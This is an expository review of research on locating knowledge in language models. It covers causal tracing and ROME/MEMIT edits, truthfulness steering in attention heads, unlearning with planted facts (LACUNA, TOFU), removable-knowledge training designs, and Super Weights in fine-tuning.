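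They acknowledge a difficulty with their account, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. The evidence on this is unclear. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues to claim that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study to claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

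Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more detailed mechanism, which they illustrate with a small network. It turns an input x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The first unit carries x but has no connection to the output. The second would strongly affect the output if something activated it, but it is always zero. Only the third computes the output. If an experimenter runs the network with x = 1 and patches in the value from a run with x = 0, but only along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally, the activations become (0.5, −0.5, 1). The output y then changes from 1 to −1 + 1 = 0, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

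An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its output matrix W maps many combinations of neuron activations to zero. Those combinations can still carry information about the subject. W can also write to directions in the residual stream that the layer does not normally use for the fact being edited. A rank-one edit to W can map those combinations to these directions, so that information the layer used to discard produces a new answer.

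To test this in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues replaced ROME edits with changes to activations along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, these changes had much the same effect as the edits. When they removed the part of each direction that W maps to zero, the rewrite score fell below 0.001, which showed that the intervention had depended on information the unedited layer does not pass on.

In a related experiment on factual recall, patching one direction in an MLP layer could change the model's answer, while patching the layer's entire activation had a negligible effect. This is hard to explain if the layer was supplying the fact. Makelov and colleagues conclude that ROME's success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. They don't consider the new pathway a flaw, since an edit is supposed to change the model. Their comparison covers only the rewrite score and the overall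 size of the disturbance, so it doesn't show whether related facts change as they should.

An example from Benz and colleagues, using the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", is consistent with this. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the token "Cape" is the first sign of the answer, entering the top ten candidates at layer 39, and "South" ranks first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranks first by layer 24. The edit seems to insert the answer directly instead of updating the process that normally retrieves it.

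### What tracing gets right on average

Tracing did lead researchers to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues cite this result in defense of tracing, though they note that testing token positions fact by fact would give stronger evidence. Tracing also led researchers to MLP layers, but attention layers can have large tracing effects too, so researchers needed editing experiments to show that MLP weights are the better target.

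Park and Jo tested whether the choice of position carries over to masked diffusion models, which start with a block of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. These models can use text on both sides of a gap, so the last subject token might have lost its special role. It did not. In three such models, they applied MEMIT to the best group of four layers and varied the token:

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | Answer position |
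| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

The figures are the share of edits that made the model produce the new answer. In DiffuGPT-m, tracing effects were largest at the first subject token, but the last subject token was by far the best place to edit. So even for token positions, tracing finds the right region more reliably than the exact position.

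The evidence on layers is more mixed. For two other diffusion models, Park and Jo compared the average tracing effect of each group of four layers with the success of edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working beyond the layers with large tracing effects. Gradient attribution and a test that set MLP outputs to zero each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream, so noise in the tracing method does not explain the weak result there. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit in all their models by trying edits and measuring the results.

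These correlations don't contradict the near-zero ones in GPT-J. Park and Jo asked whether the average tracing profile across a model's layers resembles the average editing profile. Hase and colleagues asked whether a fact with a larger tracing effect at some layer is easier to edit there. In some models, the average profiles can be fairly similar even if the size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer doesn't predict how easy the fact is to edit there.

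### Choosing one layer for every fact

Datta and colleagues measured how much an engineer could gain by knowing the best layer for each fact. Using R-ROME, they tried every layer for every fact and kept the best result. They compared this with the best single layer for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. The figures are the average share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly:

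| Model | Choice of layer | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Best for each fact | 100.0% | 89.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | One for all | 99.9% | 82.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Best for each fact | 96.9% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | One for all | 96.7% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.95% |
| Gemma3-12B | Best for each fact | 100.0% | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
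| Gemma3-12B | One for all | 97.6% | 85.4% | 97.9% | 100.0% |

For each model, the gap between the two rows is the most that any method of choosing a single layer for each fact could add on this measure. Outside WikiBio, the gap is at most 2.4 points. Even that probably overstates the possible gain, because picking the best of dozens of attempts for each fact also picks up lucky results.

A good layer for one dataset was usually good for others on the same model, but the good layers were in different parts of different models. In practice, an engineer can find one by trying edits on a small sample of facts. Datta and colleagues also propose a faster method, Layer Gradient Analysis, which scores each layer by

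score(L) = Σ g_old(L) · g_new(L)

Here g_old and g_new are the gradients of the loss on the old and new answers with respect to that layer's weights, and the sum covers a sample of facts. The score is high where the weights strongly affect both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions. It estimates where an edit will be effective without requiring the fact to be located first.

Layers chosen this way mostly beat layers chosen by causal tracing, though often not by much. On GPT-2 XL, the overall score improved by an average of 1.94% across editing methods and datasets. The largest gain in rewriting accuracy was 19.2%, for WikiBio on Gemma3-12B. An exception was EMMET on WikiBio, where tracing gave the better overall score. Tracing also beat choosing layers at random, so its average profile is useful when nothing better is available, but testing edits directly is a safer way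 to choose layers.

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) offers a possible counterexample. It reports that its method, which localizes facts to individual neurons, did best among locate-then-edit methods at making the edit, extending it to related questions and leaving other facts alone, though with some loss of fluency. Methods that relied on causal tracing often disturbed similar but unrelated facts. Finer localization may well help to contain an edit, even if tracing doesn't help to choose a layer. But the methods also differ in how they change the weights, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain comes from location. Applying the same update to randomly chosen neurons would be a cleaner test.

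Changing how an edit is computed can greatly affect its success, even when the location stays the same. MEMIT did badly on diffusion language models when the new answer was several tokens long, because it optimised the edit only for a fully masked answer. Park and Jo kept the same location but also optimised for partly filled answers, which raised success on four-token answers in LLaDA from 39% to 73% with the same number of optimisation steps.

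All these experiments on layers use short factual prompts and models with at most 12 billion parameters, and they mostly test ROME, its successors and limited fine-tuning of MLP layers. They provide little evidence about larger models or about knowledge that can't be expressed as a subject, a relation and an object.

### What a successful edit proves about location

Researchers often reason in the other direction and treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

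1. A search method picks out location L as responsible for behaviour B.
2. An edit confined to L changes B as intended.
3. Such an edit would probably fail if B did not reside at L.
4. Therefore, B probably resides at L.

Experiments usually establish the second premise and leave the third untested. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

P(edit succeeds | B resides at L) / P(edit succeeds | B resides elsewhere)

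If edits succeed at almost every layer, a success is about as likely at a layer that doesn't store the fact as at one that does, so it is almost no evidence of where the fact is stored. This is roughly the case for ROME in GPT-J, where the average rewrite score was above 96% at all but one of the layers tested.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the third premise on a different kind of edit and behaviour. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

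Wang and Veitch started with an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each attention head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steers each one by adding a multiple of the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. They scored the resulting text for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model could not score well just by refusing to answer.

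With this edit, the selected heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many localization studies lack this kind of random control.

But the comparison with random heads was unfair, because the probe and the steering direction come from the same activations. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate and its steering direction is mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because their edits were worse. A fair comparison would use the best possible edit for each head.

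### Optimised edits to chosen heads

To find such edits, Wang and Veitch trained the model to prefer true answers with a method called IPO. For a question x with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, it minimises

[ log( (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) / (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

Here π₀ is the original model's probability and π is the edited model's. The loss is lowest when training has raised the probability of the true answer, relative to that of the false one, by an amount that depends on τ.

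They trained only a rank-one LoRA correction to the matrix W that writes the heads' outputs to the residual stream. If o is the list of outputs from all 32 heads in a layer, ordinary rank-one LoRA changes what the layer writes by

⟨a, o⟩ b

where a and b are trained vectors. The vector b is a direction in the residual stream, so it doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with Wb, which splits into a separate term for each head:

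⟨a, o⟩ (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set limits the edit to directions that the chosen heads can write, and ⟨a, o⟩ determines the edit's strength for each input.

Optimising the edits removed most of the difference between selected and random heads. Training the correction across all heads gave a nearly ideal balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original steering method. Edits confined to the 16 selected heads did about as well, but edits confined to 16 random heads were often just as good, so success at the selected heads is not good evidence of localisation.

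Sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them did as well as training across all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The same share of the model's 1,024 heads would be about 210, although a sample of 24 is also compatible with anything from about 70 to 430. Even if an edit at the true location always succeeded, a success rate of 5 in 24 elsewhere would make success only about 5 times as likely at the true location. A successful edit is therefore some evidence that the search found the right location, but not much when there were 1,024 candidates.

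Most of the other 19 heads tested did worse, so heads are not interchangeable for editing. But probe accuracy didn't identify the heads that worked well.

### What the truthfulness experiment leaves open

As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the restriction applies to b but not to a. A single-head edit changes only that head's output, but the strength of the edit can depend on the outputs of every head in the layer. Editing a random head might therefore succeed partly because the edit uses information about truthfulness from other heads. Restricting a in the same way, or replacing ⟨a, o⟩ with a constant, would be a stricter test of location.

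An optimised edit also tests what a head can do after training, which may differ from what it did before. So the success of random heads does not show that truthfulness has no particular location, because the unedited model could still rely on the 16 selected heads. Wang and Veitch's results better support the narrower claim that an edit's success cannot show whether the original model relies on those heads. They make the stronger claim that localization clearly fails in their example. Ablating the selected heads, along with any backups, would test more directly whether the original model needs them.

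The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, even with optimised edits. That test compares the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers, and a model can rank a true answer above a false one even if it would never produce either. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may therefore have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though they don't regard this as rigorous evidence. The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, so the size of the effect could be quite different for others.

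The selected heads are still the better choice for an engineer using the simple steering method. The results are more of a problem for anyone hoping to monitor truthfulness by watching those 16 heads, because changing a head outside the set can alter the model's answers just as much.

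## Erasing knowledge when its true location is known

To test how much location matters, researchers have trained new facts into known weights and then tried to erase those facts. Judged by the model's answers, unlearning confined to those weights works about as well as unlearning confined to the same number of random ones. Targeting the known location may make the erased information harder to recover, but the main experiment on this did not include a comparison with randomly chosen weights.

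### Why one localization method cannot check another

Testing whether an unlearning method changes the right weights requires knowing which weights those are. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that using an attribution method's top-ranked weights as the answer is circular. The test would only measure whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, partly avoid the problem. They translate vectors in the weights into words from the model's vocabulary and choose the vectors whose words match a concept. Ablating these vectors removes the associated knowledge, which is good evidence that the model needs them, but other weights could still supply the information that passes through them.

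A cleaner solution is to plant the information in weights the experimenter chooses, by training the model on new facts and letting those facts change only the chosen weights. The experimenter then knows where the facts are stored before running any localization method.

### How LACUNA plants information

LACUNA is a set of models built this way for testing unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues made it in five steps:

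1. Take 1,200 invented people, each with an email address, a birth city, a phone number, a driver's licence number and other details, and split them into six groups.
2. Assign each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights are eligible except the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers of the model.
3. Continue training two open models from the OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. When a passage concerns someone in group g, set the gradient to zero for every weight outside that group's 5%. Ordinary text can change any weight.
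4. Train the last two layers to answer questions about personal details, using 150 people who are then left out of the tests.
5. Keep the people whose details the model can recall. Three groups supply the details to forget and the other three supply the details to retain.

In its simplest form, the update in the third step is

θ_i ← θ_i − η · m_i · ∂L/∂θ_i

where η is the learning rate and m_i is 1 for weights that belong to the group and 0 for all others. The three groups to be forgotten own 15% of the eligible weights between them, so a method that erased their details at the source would mainly change that 15%.

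Boglioni and colleagues measure this with an AUC (area under the curve). Each weight gets a score, such as how far unlearning moved it or how far it returned towards its value before the planting. The AUC is the probability that a random weight from the 15% has a higher score than a random weight from outside it, with ties counted as half. A method that ignores the location has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1. They tried several kinds of score and reported each method's highest AUC.

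### Good forgetting with poor precision

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers unlikely, and pushes less hard as they become less likely. AlphaEdit, one of the successors to ROME, edits MLP output weights in a few layers. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the details to forget and the details to retain need different changes, and trains only those modules. The fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true location and can change only the 15%. Its simple objective raises the loss on the details to forget and lowers it on the details to retain.

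These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The first two columns give the share of each answer's tokens that the model still got right:

| Method | Details to forget | Details to retain | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the email addresses and even more of the other three kinds of detail, where it got between 0.9% and 6.8% of tokens right. Yet SimNPO's AUC was never above 0.516 in either model, where 0.5 is chance. It seems to have caused the forgetting by changing weights almost everywhere.

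In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a general exam, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. MemFlex also lowered them only slightly, and it matched OracleGrad at forgetting email addresses, with an AUC of 0.500. MemFlex's main failing was that it cut the model's probability for the answers meant to be retained to almost zero, although the model still ranked them first.

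A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information. To check, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model further on other people's details and counted how many forgotten profiles came back. With email addresses, many returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after OracleGrad. This is the study's best evidence that erasing information at its source is more lasting.

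The advantage over SimNPO disappeared for the numeric details, where the two methods were equally resistant. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, even though MemFlex's precision was at chance level. OracleGrad was also worse than SimNPO at forgetting phone numbers in the first place. The larger model still got 11.0% of the tokens right after OracleGrad, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO.

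### Whether location explains the oracle's success

OracleGrad can only change weights inside the target, so its high AUC isn't a discovery about unlearning. If a fraction f of the target weights changed and no others did, scoring weights by the size of their change would give an AUC of 0.5 + 0.5f. An AUC of 0.915 would therefore mean that at most 83% of the target weights changed.

Knowing the location is only one possible reason for OracleGrad's better forgetting and lower leakage. OracleGrad also has a different objective from SimNPO and can change far fewer weights, which could limit side effects wherever those weights are. Boglioni and colleagues did not run OracleGrad's objective on all the weights or on a random 15% of them, and both runs would be needed to separate these explanations.

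The other methods' low precision is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole layers or modules, but LACUNA scatters each group's weights evenly through the model. Every layer contains about the same share of the target, so choosing one layer over another can't raise the AUC. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the chosen components and found it no better. However, they took AlphaEdit's layers from earlier work rather than rerunning causal tracing on these models, so the result is weak evidence about whether tracing can find planted information.

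The planted details may not be stored as a model would naturally store them. Models trained without the restriction memorised far more, and when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough to be usable. The groups also share no target weights, which makes it easy for an oracle to erase one person without affecting another. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, in which case there would be no such target to find.

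### The random control

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that LACUNA lacks, though with a different set-up. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about made-up authors, and two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They trained each model on 90% of the questions. Then they chose a random 10% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights on the remaining questions, so that everything the model learned from these questions was in a known set of weights.

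They then tried to erase the information by changing either only the neurons that held it or only a different random 10% of neurons. They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning objectives. WGA and NPO make the unwanted answers less likely, DPO trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted material towards a random direction.

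Comparing unlearned models is awkward because one method may forget more while another retains more. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, which produces a range from light to heavy unlearning. They plotted forgetting against retention across that range and took the area under the curve, where higher is better:

| Objective | Llama, true location | Llama, random | OLMo, true location | OLMo, random |
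| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Targeting the true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four, never by more than 0.007. None of the differences was statistically significant, including on a second measure, forgetting at a fixed loss of general ability (all p-values were above 0.3). With five seeds, the tests could have missed a small advantage, but nothing suggests a large one.

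One explanation might be that these objectives only reward changes in the model's answers, which can be achieved in many ways without undoing what training did. So Lee and colleagues tried the more direct objective of training each MLP layer's output to match that of the model that had never seen the unwanted questions. Changing the random neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true ones. The random neurons could apparently cancel the planted change from elsewhere in the same layers, much as the weight on the idle unit in the three-unit network could switch off the output.

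They also tested three methods that search for the right neurons: MemFlex, WAGLE (which scores weights using gradients) and a simple ranking by activation. This time they trained the information into the models in the ordinary way. Unlearning in a random 10% of neurons worked better than unlearning in the 10% chosen by any of the three methods. In Llama, for example, the random choice scored 0.529, and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In two follow-up tests, WAGLE did slightly better than random on this measure but worse on the second measure.

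A search for the relevant neurons can look more useful than it is when it isn't compared with a random selection. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) restricted the MLP part of an unlearning method to neurons with high attribution scores and reported that this preserved 5–6% more of Llama-2-7B's other abilities, but it did not test randomly chosen neurons. On TOFU, the model also still answered 20% of the questions it was meant to forget, compared with 10.25% under the unrestricted method, so some of the benefit may come from unlearning less.

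Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgets and retains information, and knowing the true location gave no clear benefit. The results for planted facts in *Storage Is Not Strategy* support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether further training brings the information back, so their findings don't contradict LACUNA's result on recovery.

### Planted memories and natural ones

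Planted information would be a poor test if models stored it very differently from what they memorize in ordinary training. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared the two by running the same five localization methods on each.

The planted test used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predated 2021. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and trained the output weights of a random 0.1% or 1% of its neurons until the model could recite the sentence. Each localization method then had to find those neurons.

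All five methods did far better than chance. Hard Concrete, which was adapted from pruning, did best. It learns a mask over all the neurons at once, using an objective that rewards reproducing the sentence and penalises each neuron kept. When 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B held the sentence, Hard Concrete's top 0.1% included 46% of them. Integrated gradients found 29%, and random guessing would find 0.1%.

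For the natural test, they collected passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, including famous quotations, software licences and postal addresses. Nobody knows where these reside, so Chang and colleagues set the located neurons to zero and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. They preferred this to fine-tuning the located neurons because fine-tuning can succeed in the wrong place, as Hase and colleagues had found for edits. These are the results of removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer of Pythia-6.9B except the first:

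| Method | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Ranking by activation | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random neurons | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The two tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which is some evidence that planted information is a fair substitute for natural memories, at least for comparing localization methods.

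But in the natural test, the neurons that mattered for one passage often mattered for others, especially related ones. The planted test can't show this problem. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Hard Concrete may have failed to find the neurons specific to each address, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them, in which case no choice of neurons could remove one address cleanly. LACUNA's groups have separate weights by construction, so this problem doesn't arise for its oracle.

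Chang and colleagues' results show that localization methods can find planted information, at least when it is a single sentence in a small share of the neurons. LACUNA's low AUCs come from scoring where three unlearning methods changed the weights, and none of the three uses a learned mask like Hard Concrete's. It is an open question whether such a mask could find LACUNA's scattered individual weights.

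### Targeting the layers that look up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the most favourable evidence for localization. It examines facts that models had learned naturally and argues that earlier researchers were looking for the wrong thing.

Recall of a fact can be divided into two stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, fairly early MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to select components from the extraction stage. If unlearning only damages extraction, the model still looks up the sport, and a differently worded question may elicit it.

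Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,567 athletes in three sports, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup stage, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport. Its accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such a probe, so there they patched the connections between the MLPs and the extraction stage to find which MLPs influence the answer through that stage.

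They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts. The lookup, output-based and random selections all had the same number of parameters. This table shows what happened when they tried to make a model forget which athletes play basketball:

| Parts trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
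| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Training only the components selected by attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, seems to work perfectly until the question becomes multiple choice, when the model gives the old answer 76.7% of the time. That rate is 11.0% when only the lookup MLPs are trained and 19.6% when the whole model is trained.

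Random selection is a weak control here because editing the randomly chosen parts removed almost no knowledge, even when tested with the original wording. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for random parts, which may explain part of the failure.

A better control is their random selection of MLP layers, which used the settings tuned for lookup. In experiments that aimed to replace a fact with a false one, editing the lookup MLPs beat this control and every other selection on multiple-choice questions. When the task was changing the sport of selected athletes, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple choice. This is good evidence that the choice of layers affects whether an edit carries over to a new kind of question.

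The evidence on recovery is weaker. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to as much as 63% after edits located by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after lookup edits. But editing the whole model, all MLPs or random parts gave results competitive with lookup edits, so the gap may mainly reflect an unusually bad choice of location by causal tracing rather than any special advantage of lookup MLPs.

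Guo and colleagues also trained probes on the edited models and found less trace of the original sport after lookup edits, especially in early layers. Some of that difference is automatic, because an edit confined to late layers can't change the activations in earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, editing random MLPs did about as well as lookup edits by this measure.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who compared two random sets of neurons that were both spread across the whole model, so each set could act at any depth. Guo and colleagues compared layers at different depths. Unlearning may have to act early enough to stop the lookup, but many different neurons at that depth may work.

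### Training knowledge into known parts

If knowledge is hard to locate after training, developers could decide beforehand where the model will store it. *LACUNA* suggests this for sensitive data in its conclusion, and several groups have tried versions of it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of a model's parameters for material that the developer may want to remove. During training, passages containing that material can update only those parameters. On other passages, the method temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer can remove the material by setting them to zero permanently. Unlike the experiments with planted facts, this method also shapes the rest of the model, so that it doesn't depend on the removable part.

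Confining knowledge in this way can make the model worse. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a test in which repeated passages could update only one set of MLP neurons and all other text could update only another. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated passages also damaged its general predictions, and the damage grew as training went on. According to the paper, this happens because a model needs some neurons that learn from all its data, and strict separation leaves it with none.

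Moving knowledge into removable parts is also difficult once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to gather hazardous knowledge in new experts and then delete them, using mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many separate MLP blocks called experts. Masking gradients alone left the model scoring 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the deletion, because masking keeps new information out of the old experts without removing what they already hold. The full method also makes the old experts forget the hazardous knowledge and steers relevant inputs towards the new ones. Removing either addition left more of the knowledge in the model, and even the full method needs a final clean-up step.

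In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active and learn from every article, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. For each article, a formula uses the title to pick a random set of 100 sinks to activate. Information that appears in many articles tends to end up in the shared neurons, while details found in only one article tend to end up in its sinks, where updates from other articles interfere less.

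The developer makes the model forget an article by no longer using that article's sinks. Ghosal and colleagues replaced them with the sinks of the most similar article. The model lost facts found only in the original article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. In this, it closely matched a model retrained without the article. Ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

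They also trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, giving the books their own sinks. With those sinks off, the model was trained further on part of the books, and it relearned the rest no faster than a model that had never seen the books learned it. After ordinary unlearning, the same training undid the removal within 10 steps. The design did not measurably reduce performance on four general benchmarks, where the model averaged 56.0% and a standard model of the same size averaged 55.5%.

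Ghosal and colleagues did not test models larger than 1 billion parameters. Developers also have to define the sources before training. If they divide a model by article, they can't readily remove everything it learned about one person from thousands of articles.

Switching an article's sinks off leaves the weights unchanged, while deleting them is permanent. But each sink serves about 75,000 articles (6 million × 100/8,000). Deleting one article's sinks would remove, on average, only 1.25 of any other article's 100 sinks per layer, but doing this for about 55 articles would remove half the pool. A developer who expects many requests would therefore mostly have to rely on switching sinks off, which leaves the information in the weights.

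## Whether important parameters are the right ones to fine-tune

A weight that a model depends on heavily can still be a poor choice to fine-tune. In most experiments with a random control, training the most important weights taught the model no more than training the same number of random ones, and in one case it ruined the model. The importance-based method with the best results predicts which weights will matter after fine-tuning, instead of measuring which ones matter beforehand.

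### Removing a weight and training it

Removing a weight tests how much the model relies on its present value. Training it alone tests whether a different value would help with a new task. If L is the loss on that task and w_i is the weight, the two quantities are

damage from removal = L(with w_i = 0) − L(now)

gain from training = L(now) − L(with w_i at its best value)

The parameters most important to keep when pruning can be entirely different from the ones most worth fine-tuning. Suppose the loss is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)², and earlier training has left w₁ at 3 and w₂ at 0. Pruning should keep w₁, because setting it to zero raises the loss by 9, but fine-tuning it gains nothing because it is already at its best value. Removing w₂ changes nothing because it is already zero, yet training it to 1 lowers the loss by 1, so w₂ is the better choice if only one weight can be fine-tuned.

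### Super Weights

Super Weights are the most extreme known cases of importance. They are individual parameters whose removal raises a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues discovered them by looking for spikes in the activations entering and leaving an MLP layer's output matrix. Each output of that matrix is a sum over the layer's neurons, y_r = Σ W_rj·x_j. If neuron c is far more active than the rest and W_rc is also large, the product W_rc·x_c dominates y_r. The position of the input spike therefore gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row.

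Yu and colleagues used a single pass through the model, so the spikes might have depended on the text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) checked this with 1,000 passages on OLMo-1B. Only 58 weights produced the largest spikes on at least one passage, and nine of them did so on every passage.

They also repeated the removal experiment, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing would score 25%:

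| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 to 47,951 | 60.6% to 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 to 42,024 | 73.3% to 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 to 3,543 | 81.9% to 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 to infinity | 80.3% to 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 to infinity | 80.8% to 25.1% |

For OLMo-1B, this is a 3,663-fold rise in perplexity from removing two of 1.28 billion parameters.

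In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Size alone is therefore not enough to identify a Super Weight. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), yet Qwen2.5-1.5B works just as well without them. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that not all language models have Super Weights, but this doesn't follow, because they never looked for activation spikes in those five models and may have removed the wrong weights.

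### Training only the Super Weights

If importance made a weight worth training, Super Weights should be excellent candidates. Subramanian and colleagues froze everything else in two OLMo models and trained only the top-ranked weights on ARC-Easy questions. They then added each weight's immediate neighbours in the matrix, in case the weights needed local support. For OLMo-1B they also ran two controls, one with random weights from the MLP output matrices and one with LoRA on those matrices:

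| What they trained | Trainable numbers | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Top 100 | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Top 4,096 | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Top 8,192 | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Top 4,096 and neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random MLP output weights | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
| LoRA on MLP output matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |
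| LoRA on attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

Training the top-ranked weights reduced both models to chance-level performance, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved OLMo-1B. The random control used only one seed and one model, but it rules out the explanation that 4,096 weights are too few to learn anything useful.

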